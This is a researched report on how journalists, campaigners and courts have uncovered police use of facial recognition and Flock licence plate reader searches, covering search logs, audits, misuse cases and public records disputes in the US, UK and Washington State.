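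A 2022 city ordinance already required the New Orleans police to report their facial recognition searches to the city council. It let them send a still image of a suspect in a violent crime to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The reports showed that these searches had helped in only one case leading to an arrest since October 2022, and they did not mention Project NOLA. A resident who trusted the reports would have concluded that the police hardly used facial recognition.

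The reporters combined police reports, court records and internal emails with Project NOLA's own Facebook posts. Most of the detailed police reports they obtained left out facial recognition, but Project NOLA boasted of it in its posts. In one case, a detective was looking for a man who had snatched a mobile phone. The police report mentioned only that Lagarde had helped to identify him. Project NOLA's post explained that Lagarde had searched by clothing to find better pictures of the man, then used facial recognition to get a possible name. Once the police had a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter.

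Lagarde would not say who made the cameras, but product codes on the backs of several matched a model from a retailer that has resold equipment made by Dahua, a Chinese company. The officers' app was Dahua's. The maker's identity mattered because US law bars agencies from spending federal money on Dahua's products.

The strongest evidence of use came from an April 2025 email in which the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the automated alerts until she was sure they were lawful. A police spokesman nevertheless told the paper that the department did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of AI connected with the network. The paper had started asking in February for records about the alerts, and Kirkpatrick said a captain had raised the problem during a review.

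The number of arrests the system led to is still uncertain. Project NOLA claimed at least 34, but Lagarde said he posted only a small fraction of his successful matches, and a police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role. Without a full list of cases, The Washington Post could not tell whether the system had misidentified anyone. New Orleans's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said a private group does not have to share its matches with the defence, which makes disclosure in criminal trials a less reliable way to learn about them.

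In WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, Lagarde maintains that he was open about facial recognition from the start. His claim has some support, since Project NOLA wrote publicly on Facebook in 2023 that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". But it took the police records to show what officers were doing with the database.

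### Asking for the number of searches

The British police run some of their retrospective facial recognition searches on photographs that people supplied for their passports. Wilding and Hymas, in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, revealed that this had been going on since at least 2019. They had sent the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, a freedom of information request, and its figures showed 391 searches over five years. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, later obtained yearly numbers, which appear in Privacy International's *Revealed*:

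| Year | Searches of passport photographs | Searches of immigration photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | No figure given |
| 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| 2024 | 377 (January to October) | 102 |
| 2025 | No figure given | 34 (to mid-May) |

These are counts of actual use, which the French inspectors could not get even from inside the ministry. The difference probably lies in how the searches work. British officers had to send each request to the Passport Office, which approved them one by one and so could keep count, while French officers ran BriefCam on their own computers.

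The British numbers do not fit together perfectly. Wilding and Boffey, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, reported more than 1,000 passport searches in two years and up to 110 immigration searches in 2024. If the two years were 2023 and 2024, the police must have run more than 206 passport searches in the last two months of 2024, after averaging about 38 a month until then:

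1,000 − 417 − 377 = 206

The figures more likely cover different periods or different forces, since the passport figures in the table come from 31 forces. The rise between 2020 and 2023 is far too large for such differences to explain, but I would not rely much on small changes after that.

The yearly counts also don't show which offences the searches were for. The Home Office told Wilding and Hymas that police searched passport photographs only for the most serious offences, but the policing minister, Chris Philp, had announced plans in October 2023 to use them for burglary, theft and shoplifting. Further requests produced internal documents in which officials judged the passport searches "not high risk" and noted that they had not asked the data protection regulator for advice.

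Official watchdogs have also struggled to keep up. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, recounts that Britain's first biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, heard in January 2014 that police planned to make custody photographs searchable by face, and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later he learned that they had uploaded 12 million photographs and switched the search on five days earlier. In December 2025 Wilding revealed a police AI tool that uses licence plate reader data to pick out drivers making "suspicious" journeys.

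### When officials dispute the documents

Information requests can also produce documents whose meaning is unclear. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) relied on such requests to reveal trials at eight British railway stations, including Euston and Waterloo in London. Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs the tracks and major stations, had connected some of its older security cameras to Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, according to TechSpot.

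The documents described software that could classify passengers as happy, sad or angry. Network Rail had written that this could help "measure satisfaction" and increase revenue from advertising and shops. But in The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, a spokesperson said no emotions were analysed. The company accepted that it had sent images to Amazon to estimate passengers' age and gender, a part of the trial it had since ended.

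Gregory Butler, whose company Purple Transform worked on the trials, gave a different account. Security Today reports that he told WIRED that emotion recognition was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active. This implies that the function was on for a time. Butler had less reason than Network Rail to deny it and was probably closer to the software, so his account seems more likely. It would be hard to confirm, though, because storing no images protects passengers' privacy but also leaves auditors without the evidence they would need to check whether the software had analysed passengers' faces.

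### Luck and the risk to sources

Most of these systems ran for years before the public heard of them.

| System | Earliest known use | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BriefCam in France | 2015 | November 2023 | Leaked ministry documents |
| British passport searches | 2019 or earlier | 2024 | An information request |
| Network Rail trials | 2022 | June 2024 | An information request |
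| New Orleans alerts | Early 2023 | May 2025 | Police and court records, emails and Facebook posts |

The typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table includes only systems that somebody found. Several discoveries depended on luck. A French official put the advice to keep quiet in writing, and Lagarde liked to publicise arrests. An agency that learned from these cases could easily avoid both mistakes.

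Leaks also put people in danger. Human Rights Watch describes how the authorities in Xinjiang forcibly disappear critics, and it changed the names of all the former residents it quoted and withheld where it met them. French police officers face nothing comparable, but Disclose's source still spoke anonymously. Anonymity protects sources, but it also keeps readers from judging how much of the police force an unnamed officer could see.

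Reading tenders and filing information requests puts fewer people at risk, and other researchers can repeat both. These methods work only if officials have written down what an outsider wants to know. In France, even government inspectors could not reconstruct what officers had done with BriefCam, because its log did not record which functions they chose. Flock Safety advertises a search history and audit logs for FreeForm, so an officer's search for a person on a skateboard should at least leave a record.

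## What have police search logs revealed?

Each time an officer searches Flock's licence plate reader data, the software adds a row to a search log. Public records requests have uncovered well over a hundred million of these rows. Journalists and campaigners have used them to find out who searches, how often and, less reliably, why.

### What a row contains

The website Have I Been Flocked? collects police search logs, and its guide *How to Request Audit Logs* lists their columns. The row below is invented and leaves out an ID number and the Moderation column.

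| Column | Invented entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | K. Doe | The user, usually a police officer |
| Org Name | Elm County Sheriff | The agency the user works for |
| Networks and devices searched | 4,100 and 61,300 | How widely the user searched |
| Time Frame | 1–8 May 2025 | The period of sightings the user asked for |
| License Plate | ABC1234 | The plate, or part of one |
| Reason | inv | The user's stated reason |
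| Case # | (blank) | A case number, if the user gives one |
| Filters | Texas | Details such as the vehicle's make or state |
| Search Time | 8 May 2025, 14:03 | When the user ran the search |
| Search Type | lookup | The kind of search |
| Text Prompt | (blank) | The description typed, in a search such as FreeForm |

The row shows what the officer searched for, but not whether any camera had recorded the car. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, notes that the logs leave out search results.

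Each police department's cameras form what Flock calls a network. The department can keep its network private, or share it with chosen agencies, its state or the whole country. When a deputy in Texas searches nationwide, Flock adds the same row to the log of every network the search covers. A department can download an organisation log, which lists searches by its own staff, and a network log, which lists outsiders' searches of its cameras. Anyone who obtains a small town's network log can therefore read what thousands of other agencies were looking for.

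### Searches for immigration agents

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* was based on the search log of one police department, in Danville, Illinois. Researchers who wanted to stay anonymous had obtained the log through a public records request. It contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run for federal agents, as informal favours to them, or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, had no contract with Flock, but it could get searches through any officer with a login who was willing to run them.

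The total is based on a count of keywords and on statements about the searches that 404 Media collected from police departments and sheriffs' offices. It still includes different kinds of searches, some of which may have concerned ordinary crimes.

Denver's police log showed more than 1,400 searches on ICE's behalf since June 2024, according to ACLU of Colorado (2025), although the mayor's administration had repeatedly said that it shared no data with ICE. The police withheld the log for more than three months, then sent council members a heavily redacted copy in July 2025. Denver had tightened its sharing in April and now shared only with agencies in Colorado, but some of those were also searching on ICE's behalf. Police in Loveland, for example, admitted letting a federal agent use their access.

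UWCHR compared the logs with each department's list of the agencies it had agreed to share its network with. It requested records from 48 agencies in Washington, where state law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. At least eight agencies had chosen to share directly with the Border Patrol. At least ten other police departments had not, but their logs showed Border Patrol searches too, a mismatch that neither record would have revealed alone. The Border Patrol ran thousands of these searches across the state between May and August 2025, with reasons ranging from "narcotics trafficking" to "immigration" and "targeting".

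Flock said the access came from a previously undisclosed pilot programme. It admitted it had "communicated poorly" and "inadvertently provided inaccurate information", and it moved federal users into a separate category that nationwide searches no longer include. UWCHR could not establish whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access or whether the ten departments had opted in to nationwide sharing without realising what it would allow. The logs of at least five other agencies, including Olympia's police, contained no Border Patrol searches, so the Border Patrol did not have access to every agency's data.

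In November 2025, Cleveland turned on a Flock filter meant to block immigration searches. *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*, a cleveland.com investigation republished by IRTF Cleveland, found 163 such searches in the log for the 30 days from 28 December. City spokesman Jamil Hairston said Flock had mistakenly connected the fire and ambulance services' drones to the national network for a few days, and that the searches had reached only those drones, which can't read license plates.

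Hairston's explanation may be right. If it is, the log should show all 163 searches within those few days. But each row gives only the number of networks and devices searched, not whether a search reached a camera or a drone. Flock had not answered cleveland.com's questions when the article appeared. In nearby Shaker Heights, activists found hundreds of immigration searches, and officials admitted that nobody had switched the filter on.

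### Protests, a slur and an abortion

EFF used public records requests to collect logs of more than 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF (2025) found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. Officers often gave only "protest" as the reason. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 protest-related searches. Sheriff's staff in Spokane, Washington, searched for a work van, a bus or a box truck and gave the reason as "no kings", the name of a nationwide protest against the Trump administration. In Tempe, Arizona, officers appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period.

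Some of these searches probably had a good reason. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody planned to harm protesters. But most entries listed no crime, so a reader can't tell whether police were investigating a crime at a protest or monitoring the protest itself.

EFF also found in the logs that more than 80 agencies had used a slur or stereotype about Romani people in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a Flock feature that finds vehicles travelling together.

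When EFF contacted some of the departments, several acknowledged that the language was inappropriate and said they would deal with it internally. Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, said their two dozen searches concerned a single suspected contracting fraud, but agreed that the wording was wrong. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had run more than 150 of the searches, defended them, saying its detectives had to use the exact terms already attached to a case to find information. That might explain searching a case file for those words, but a plate reader finds a car by its plate or appearance, and what an officer types in the reason field doesn't affect the results.

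The best-known log entry came from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, where an officer entered "had an abortion, search for female" on 9 May 2025. The officer ran two searches, and the second covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks, according to EFF. Some of the cameras were in Washington, where abortion is legal, and the entry appears in the log of a small police department there.

Police described it as a missing-person case, and Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told customers that the woman's family feared for her life. But EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus, logged evidence of the abortion and consulted prosecutors about charges. According to 404 Media's *Texas police used AI to write report about using Flock*, the police reports don't mention a worried family. The only person who expressed concern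 was the woman's partner, whom 404 Media describes as abusive. The log entry started this inquiry, but it took the case documents to show that the official account was wrong.

### How much is a typed reason worth?

Apart from the Border Patrol searches, these findings depend on the reasons officers chose to type, and many officers type very little. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) includes figures from Norfolk, which is being sued by the database's publisher, the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. Users there ran 230,000 searches in two years and gave only "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for almost a third of them. One officer was able to enter "la la la la" repeatedly. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) lists "LMAO" and "idk" among the reasons officers gave elsewhere. In EFF's dataset of 12 million searches, about 20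 percent had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect".

The absence of a word from a log therefore doesn't prove that officers ran no searches of that kind. An officer looking for a protester or a former wife can type "inv" as the reason. Even an accurate reason can leave out the context. EFF describes a driver who made a rude gesture at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees and then allegedly forced one of the vehicles to brake hard. An officer searched for the driver's plate seven times and gave the reason as "assault on agent". EFF could connect those searches to a dispute over immigration enforcement because federal prosecutors charged the driver, but a keyword search for "protest" would have missed them.

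The presence of a word in a search log can also mislead. EFF removed one agency from its list of those using anti-Romani language after learning that the word was someone's name. It also corrected an entry that it had attributed to the wrong department.

The counts are best read as minimums, because nobody knows how many more protest searches were logged as "inv". The hundreds identified among 12 million searches come to fewer than one in 12,000. The counts also measure searches rather than people, so one officer searching for the same car a hundred times would add a hundred to the total.

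The released logs are also not a random sample, because they come from departments that agreed to release them or had to. This matters less for nationwide searches, because the same row appears in the log of every network that shares nationally. Danville's log was probably about as good a guide to those searches as Chicago's would have been. But a search limited to a town's own cameras, which is all an officer would need to follow a neighbour around town, appears only in that town's organisation log.

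Police search logs may omit some attempted searches. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) says that Flock does not log searches its software flags as problematic. If so, an officer whose immigration search is flagged can try again with a different reason, and the log will show only the reason that worked.

### Officers who followed people they knew

An officer who stalks someone rarely enters the true reason for a search, but repeated searches for the same plate can reveal the stalking. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in the search log. Authorities later arrested a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

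The Institute for Justice has collected such cases from news reports and public records. By December 2026 its database held 279 incidents. They include misread plates and improper data sharing, but most involve people who allegedly used plate readers for personal reasons. Most entries do not explain how the misuse came to light. Sorting the 37 personal cases for which the database or a local news report gives an origin produces this:

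| What exposed the misuse | Cases |
|---|---|
| The department's own audit | 17 |
| A reporter's question or analysis | 11 |
| A complaint or court application by the victim or another member of the public | 5 |
| A colleague's concerns, or an investigation of another officer | 2 |
| A person who found their own plate on Have I Been Flocked? | 2 |

The 17 include three employees in Coweta County, Georgia, who resigned during an audit of their searches, and an officer in Shively, Kentucky. Katko reports in *Shively police officer arrested after Flock audit uncovers thousands of unauthorized searches* that an automated audit found more than 2,000 searches involving the mother of the officer's child. She had a protection order against him at the time, according to the Institute for Justice.

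In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit found that an officer had searched for an ex-girlfriend's license plates 28 times in ten days, and the police department fired him. In October 2026, the department suspended three more officers with pay over Flock misuse that the database does not describe.

Internal audits can work, but departments tended to start them late. More than 100 of the 279 incidents are dated August or September 2026. The database dates each incident by when the misuse began, if known, and otherwise by when it was first reported. The cluster probably reflects when departments and reporters began to look, since so many officers are unlikely to have started misusing the cameras in the same two months. Some of the misuse had gone on for a long time. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times over 22 months. In Lufkin, Texas,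 an officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

An internal audit is also a weak check on the person who runs it. The database includes police chiefs in Illinois, Georgia and Kansas and a sheriff in Idaho. The Illinois chief allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife as well.

### Who reads the logs?

Police chiefs often assure city councils that somebody audits the logs regularly. For network logs, this is a bigger promise than it sounds. van Pelt, in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, estimates that any town that promises to review nationwide searches has to read about 150,000 a week. Van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked? and campaigns against the cameras. At one minute for each search, the work would take:

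150,000 / 60 = 2,500 hours a week

2,500 / 40 = 62.5 full-time reviewers

Van Pelt's figure may be too low. Cleveland's log grows by close to one million searches a month, or about 230,000 a week, which would require 96 reviewers. The city said it audited its log regularly, but the immigration searches went unnoticed for months until a reporter asked about them. Several cities in Washington refused UWCHR's requests, saying their staff had never reviewed the network logs.

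A department can more easily audit its own searches. Atlanta's police spent a month auditing 115,578 of them and flagged about 79, or 0.07 percent, for further review, Abusaid (2026) reports in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*. By November the department had set up monthly audits and expected to finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days, according to WSB Radio's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). The actual rate of misuse could be lower or higher than 0.07 percent, since some flagged searches may turn out to be proper and an improper search with a plausible reason can go unflagged.

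Misuse this rare is almost impossible to find with a small sample. Goin (2026), in *Biannual Flock Audit*, describes how the police in Lincoln, California, checked 15 random searches and judged all of them legitimate, although two lacked a case number. If 0.07 percent of Lincoln's searches were improper, the chance of finding even one in a sample of 15 would be:

1 − 0.9993¹⁵ ≈ 1 percent

An audit like Lincoln's can show whether officers fill in the form. A better way to find an officer who is stalking someone is to have software list every plate that a single officer has searched for many times, and then ask that officer why.

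Auditors can also look for searches that one agency ran on another's behalf. FOX 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police found 299 such searches over about a year. A regional intelligence centre had run them for federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids. They made up 0.005 percent of all searches, so a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly have missed them.

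Flock now markets itself partly on such checks. Duffy (2026) reports in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* that the company introduced new safety controls in August 2026 to try to ease fears of police misuse.

### A search engine for the logs

Reading even one town's log takes a lot of work, and a driver would not know which town's log to request. The website Have I Been Flocked? pools the logs that agencies have released, so anyone can enter a plate and see whether a Flock user has searched for it. Volunteers upload the files unedited, because edited copies would be harder to verify. Flock often shortens users' names, so the site uses other public records to work out the full names.

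In the autumn of 2026, Have I Been Flocked? listed 243,098,172 searches and 4,686,527 plates. At Cleveland's rate of about a million searches a month, nationwide searches alone would take about 20 years to reach that total, but Flock was founded in 2017. So the total must include many local and statewide searches, or count some searches more than once.

A result on the site means that somebody searched for the plate. It does not show that a camera recorded the car or that the police suspected the driver. The site contains records of searches, not of drivers' movements, although the ACLU of Maine wrote that it lets people find out whether it has records of their "comings and goings". Finding no result is even less informative, because most agencies have not released their logs, and those that did often removed the plate numbers first.

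The site can show plates only because some departments failed to remove them. One department's mistake exposed searches by thousands of others, because its network log also recorded their searches. 404 Media found that the released logs revealed details of many active investigations. A suspect could use them to check whether the police were looking for a particular car, and an abusive partner could do the same to find out whether the police were looking for someone who had fled.

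The logs also contained personal information other than license plates, because officers sometimes pasted whole documents into the reason or case number field. Van Pelt describes a Houston entry that included a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, with only the plate blacked out. More than 3,000 agencies had received that entry before the public saw it.

The ACLU of Maine called the release of license plate numbers a significant privacy problem, but it blamed the police departments and argued that a website has every right to publish what a government has released. Flock blamed the website, complaining to van Pelt's web hosts that the site infringed Flock's intellectual property and "poses an immediate threat to public safety", 404 Media reports.

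People have also used the exposed plates to protect themselves. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive police officer found on the site that he had been searching for her. In Berkeley, Illinois, an officer resigned after something a person found on the site led to an investigation. If every department had redacted its logs properly, both people would have had to rely on the police to notice.

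A safer design would let people check their own plates after proving they own the car. The site can't verify ownership because it has no access to vehicle registrations, but a police department could.

### What Flock has removed

In June 2025 Langley promised that Flock kept every search and its reason "preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency" whose cameras the search included. Six months later the company removed license plates, vehicle descriptions, officers' names and typed reasons from the network logs, citing the safety of officers and investigations. Flock vice-president Chris Colwell announced the change in an email and suggested that customers consider switching from nationwide to statewide sharing until Flock had better redaction tools. Around the same time, Flock began requiring officers to choose a reason from an approved menu instead of typing one.

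The Houston entry shows that Flock had a real problem to solve, but the company hid the information from its police customers as well as the public. A police chief who wants to know which officer in another state searched the town's cameras, and for whose car, now has to ask that officer's department. Van Pelt argues that a length limit on the reason field would have stopped officers from pasting in whole reports, and that software could leave names and plates in the log and redact them only when an agency releases it. Both changes would have addressed much of the danger without hiding the search from the agency whose cameras were used.

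Flock had also trimmed the shorter logs that some departments publish on its transparency pages. Have I Been Flocked? quotes Flock's explanation that "the burden of compliance shouldn't stand in the way of public safety".

The change to network logs affects some of the earlier findings much more than others:

| Finding | What it relied on | Could a network log still show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol searches in Washington | Agency's name | Yes |
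| Immigration searches in Danville, Denver and Cleveland | Reason | Only if the officer chooses a reason that mentions immigration |
| Protest searches and slurs | Typed reason | Mostly not |
| The abortion search | Typed reason | Almost certainly not |
| One officer repeatedly searching for one plate | Officer's name and plate | No |
| A driver's own plate on Have I Been Flocked? | Plate | No |

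Researchers can still look for most of this in organisation logs, which keep the names and plates, but they would need the log from each agency. EFF learned about 3,900 agencies from far fewer releases, and repeating its study would now take thousands of requests. To find the abortion search, somebody would have had to think to ask Johnson County, Texas, for its log.

Search logs still reveal a little more than Colwell's email implied. In November 2026, Have I Been Flocked? still listed the reason and case number as readable in a network log, and only the names and plates as hidden. Cleveland's log from the weeks after the change included menu choices such as "other-investigation" and "other-other", but the Florida wildlife agency's searches were also labeled "I.C.E.", so some of what officers enter is still visible.

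Officers used to type their own reasons for searches, and one typed "la la la la." They now have to choose from a menu of approved reasons, which includes "other-other." Searches are now easier to count by type, but it is harder to see what they were for.

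## What happens when agencies refuse to release records?

An agency that wants to keep its search logs or contracts private has several chances to refuse a public records request. New York City's police used most of them after Amnesty International asked in September 2020 how they had watched that year's Black Lives Matter protests. In November 2025, Amnesty published what it had learned.

### From request to lawsuit

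A request has to describe records that already exist, because agencies generally don't have to answer questions or write anything new. Officials search for the records, decide whether an exemption covers any of them, and black out the exempt parts of the rest. A requester who gets nothing, or too little, can usually appeal and then sue. Amnesty sued with the help of a law firm and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group. Most of these dates come from S.T.O.P.'s *Amnesty International USA against New York City Police Department*:

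| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2020 | Amnesty files its request |
| 29 January 2021 | The police refuse it |
| 26 February 2021 | Amnesty appeals to the police department |
| 10 March 2021 | The department rejects the appeal |
| 15 July 2021 | Amnesty sues |
| 2022 | A judge orders the police to release 2,700 documents |
| November 2025 | Amnesty and S.T.O.P. publish their findings |

The police argued in court that the number of records made the request burdensome. Justice Laurence Love found that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" this, Amnesty International UK reported. In another case about surveillance records, a New York appeals court rejected the same argument because a police lawyer had testified to the burden without saying how many contracts or roughly how many pages were involved, according to New York Appellate Digest's *NYPD Properly Required to Release Documents*.

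Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) describes the documents. One was a report about two men at the Times Square celebrations on New Year's Eve 2019, who "were not dancing like everyone else". One of them had shouted into his phone in a Middle Eastern language. The police used facial recognition on both men. The police also used facial recognition to identify two singers because of what was in their music video, and a protester who had written "cops should die" online.

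The two groups want to ban facial recognition and chose which documents to highlight, so these examples can't show how common such searches were. But the Times Square report is hard to dismiss because it comes from the police's own files and gives the reason for the search. It was released too late to help anyone arrested in 2020 with their defence, but the city council could still consider it when deciding on two proposed bans, each sponsored by a majority of members.

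Requesters may even have to return records that an agency released by mistake. In an earlier lawsuit, the New York police first told Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology that they could find no relevant records on facial recognition, then produced 3,700 pages. In 2019 a judge ordered the researchers to return 20 pages that the city had mistakenly sent unredacted, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy researcher ordered to return 20 accidentally shared pages*. The city then made a similar mistake and asked for those documents back too. The judge replied, "Two is more than I can tolerate at this time," according to Biometric Update's *New York seeks return of police facial recognition documents from privacy researcher*.

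### The reasons agencies give

Police often say that releasing records would expose their methods or damage an investigation. The Massachusetts State Police argued this when the ACLU asked where their license plate readers were and how officers searched the data. They also cited an exemption for critical infrastructure. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Court Rules State Police Must Disclose License Plate Reader Locations* (2026) reports that a judge ruled on 2 September 2026 that the police had not justified withholding the camera locations or copies of the search logs with plate numbers blacked out.

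In 2012, EFF and the ACLU asked the Los Angeles police and the county sheriff for a week of plate reader data. The agencies refused, treating every scan as part of an investigation. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that, in EFF's summary, data collected indiscriminately on millions of law-abiding drivers are not investigative records. But the court accepted another reason for secrecy, that releasing the raw data would reveal where people had been, so it sent the case back for a judge to consider whether the agencies could release an anonymised version.

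The trade secrets exemption protects a supplier's designs and other commercial information from its competitors. Agencies may cite it when an auditor asks for test results, software settings or prices. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier for US federal agencies to use in 2019, when it ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that they need not show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption is a poor reason to withhold a search log, since police officers make the entries.

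An agency can also refuse to say whether any records exist, arguing that either answer would reveal a secret. American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA declined to discuss in the 1970s. In 2018, New York's highest court let the city's police give this response to two Muslim men who had asked for records of police surveillance of them. This kind of refusal is especially hard to challenge because the requester has to argue about documents that may not exist.

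Privacy is the most serious objection to releasing scan data, but in several recent cases agencies have also argued that they don't have the records because the vendor holds them. When Everett's local newspaper, The Herald, asked for search logs, Everett and Arlington in Washington State replied that Flock held the logs and that their staff had never opened them. Five other cities gave the paper theirs, according to The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025). Under Everett's reasoning, a city can cite its own failure to check its logs as a reason to withhold them.

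Police in Manchester, Connecticut, made a similar argument when a journalist from Inside Investigator requested data. They said they could not get it because Flock owned the database. The state's Freedom of Information Commission, which hears appeals against refusals, ruled that the police had a duty to get the data from Flock, Inside Investigator reports.

In Boulder, Colorado, a commuter asked the police on 23 December 2025 for Flock's images of his own vehicle. A records supervisor replied a week later that police could use the system only for criminal investigations. She later added, "We are not denying your request", and said the city had no such documents because it would have to run a search to produce them. In November 2026, Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let his lawsuit over the refusal go ahead. The judge has not yet decided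 whether the police had to run the search.

### An hour of footage from Stanwood

Washington's courts have tested the vendor argument most thoroughly, because of requests by Jose Rodriguez, who lives in Oregon and works as a tattoo artist in Walla Walla, Washington. The Spokesman-Review reports that he acted out of concern about privacy and safety. In April 2025 he asked the city of Stanwood for everything its Flock cameras had recorded between 5 and 6 p.m. on 30 March. In May he made similar requests to Sedro-Woolley and Everett, each for half an hour of footage.

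Rodriguez asked Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley for footage without naming a car or a crime, and no officer had looked at that footage. His requests therefore raised the question of whether an image becomes a public record when the camera takes it or only when an officer retrieves it.

In July the two cities asked Skagit County Superior Court to rule that they did not have to release the images, which made Rodriguez the defendant. They argued that downloading the images would mean creating new records, and that exemptions for police intelligence and privacy applied anyway. Their position was awkward because, as EFF found, Sedro-Woolley's contract with Flock gave the city all rights to the footage.

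Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski ruled for Rodriguez on 6 November 2025. She reasoned that the cities had paid for the images and used the system for law enforcement, so the images related to the conduct of government. The intelligence exemption covers information about a specific investigation, and these images did not relate to one. Neidzwski acknowledged "serious privacy implications" but said those implications did not determine whether the exemption applied.

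Rodriguez still got no images. He told 404 Media that both cities had let Flock's system delete them automatically while their lawyers considered his requests. The cities appealed the ruling two weeks later.

Other trial judges were free to disagree with Neidzwski, and in December a judge in Pierce County ruled that Flock records an agency had not kept were "transitory" and exempt. But on 24 February 2026, Judge Joseph Wilson of Snohomish County ruled against Everett. The city's attorney, Ramsey Ramerman, had compared Flock's system to the many databases police can consult without owning everything in them. The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) reports Wilson's answer that the city had chosen where to put the cameras and intended "to conduct business there".

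The state legislature exempted the footage from future records requests before any appeals court ruled on the question. Governor Bob Ferguson signed the law on 30 March, 34 days after Wilson's ruling, and it took effect at once. The law also limited the use of plate readers and banned using them for immigration enforcement (Goldstein-Street, 2026, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*).

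It was less clear whether the exemption covered requests people had already made. A legal consultant at MRSC, a non-profit that advises local governments, argued in *Closing the Blinds* (2026) that it did, since the state's Supreme Court had held that lawmakers may "frustrate a pending PRA request" (Public Records Act). But a Skagit judge later ruled that Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley still had to fulfil an earlier request, according to a summary of a local news story in Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. If the images are gone, as Rodriguez said, the cities can't release them despite the ruling. Everett settled its case for $25,000 in June, according to Peterson's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026).

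### What Washington closed and what it left open

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) exempts scan data from public disclosure, except for formal research that identifies nobody. It defines scan data as everything a plate reader system collects, including photographs, locations and speeds. Search logs, which the law calls audit trail data, remain open to the public, as the Association of Washington Cities (2026) confirmed in its advice to members.

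Scan data mostly show what drivers did, while search logs show what the police did. An outside audit is mainly about the police, so the law left open the more useful of the two:

| What an outsider wants to know | Can they find out in Washington? |
|---|---|
| Who searched a town's cameras, and why? | Yes, from the search log |
| Did one officer keep searching for the same car? | Probably, depending on how much of the plate the agency hides |
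| Where are the cameras, and how many alerts led to stops or arrests? | Yes, from annual reports due from December 2027 |
| What pictures do the police have of my car? | No |
| How often does the software misread a plate? | Only through formal research, unless an agency publishes the figure |

For search logs, the law also removes the excuse Everett and Arlington gave, because agencies must now obtain the logs from their vendor and keep them for two years. Each entry must include the user's name or username, the time, the search terms and a specific purpose, including the type of offence if the search is for a criminal investigation. A Washington police department that kept only the trimmed network logs Flock introduced in December 2025 would seem to fall short of these requirements.

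The law says that agencies must "partially" redact unique identifiers, such as plate numbers, but not how much of them to hide. This could matter a great deal for catching officers who stalk people. Many Washington plates have three letters followed by four digits. If an agency hid only the digits, each entry could refer to any of 10,000 plates:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

If an agency showed only the start of each plate, it would be hard to tell from one entry whose car an officer had looked up, but 300 searches by the same deputy for plates starting with the same three letters would stand out. If the agency hid the whole plate, citizens couldn't see that pattern.

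The biggest loss is that drivers can no longer get the pictures of their own cars, which can reveal errors. Route Fifty's *Arizona Senate panel advances bill that shields police surveillance cameras* describes how Jennifer Barber of Goodyear, Arizona, asked the local police for data on her plate and received images of other people's vehicles. She was told that nobody would correct or delete them. A Washington driver could have the same problem and never learn of it.

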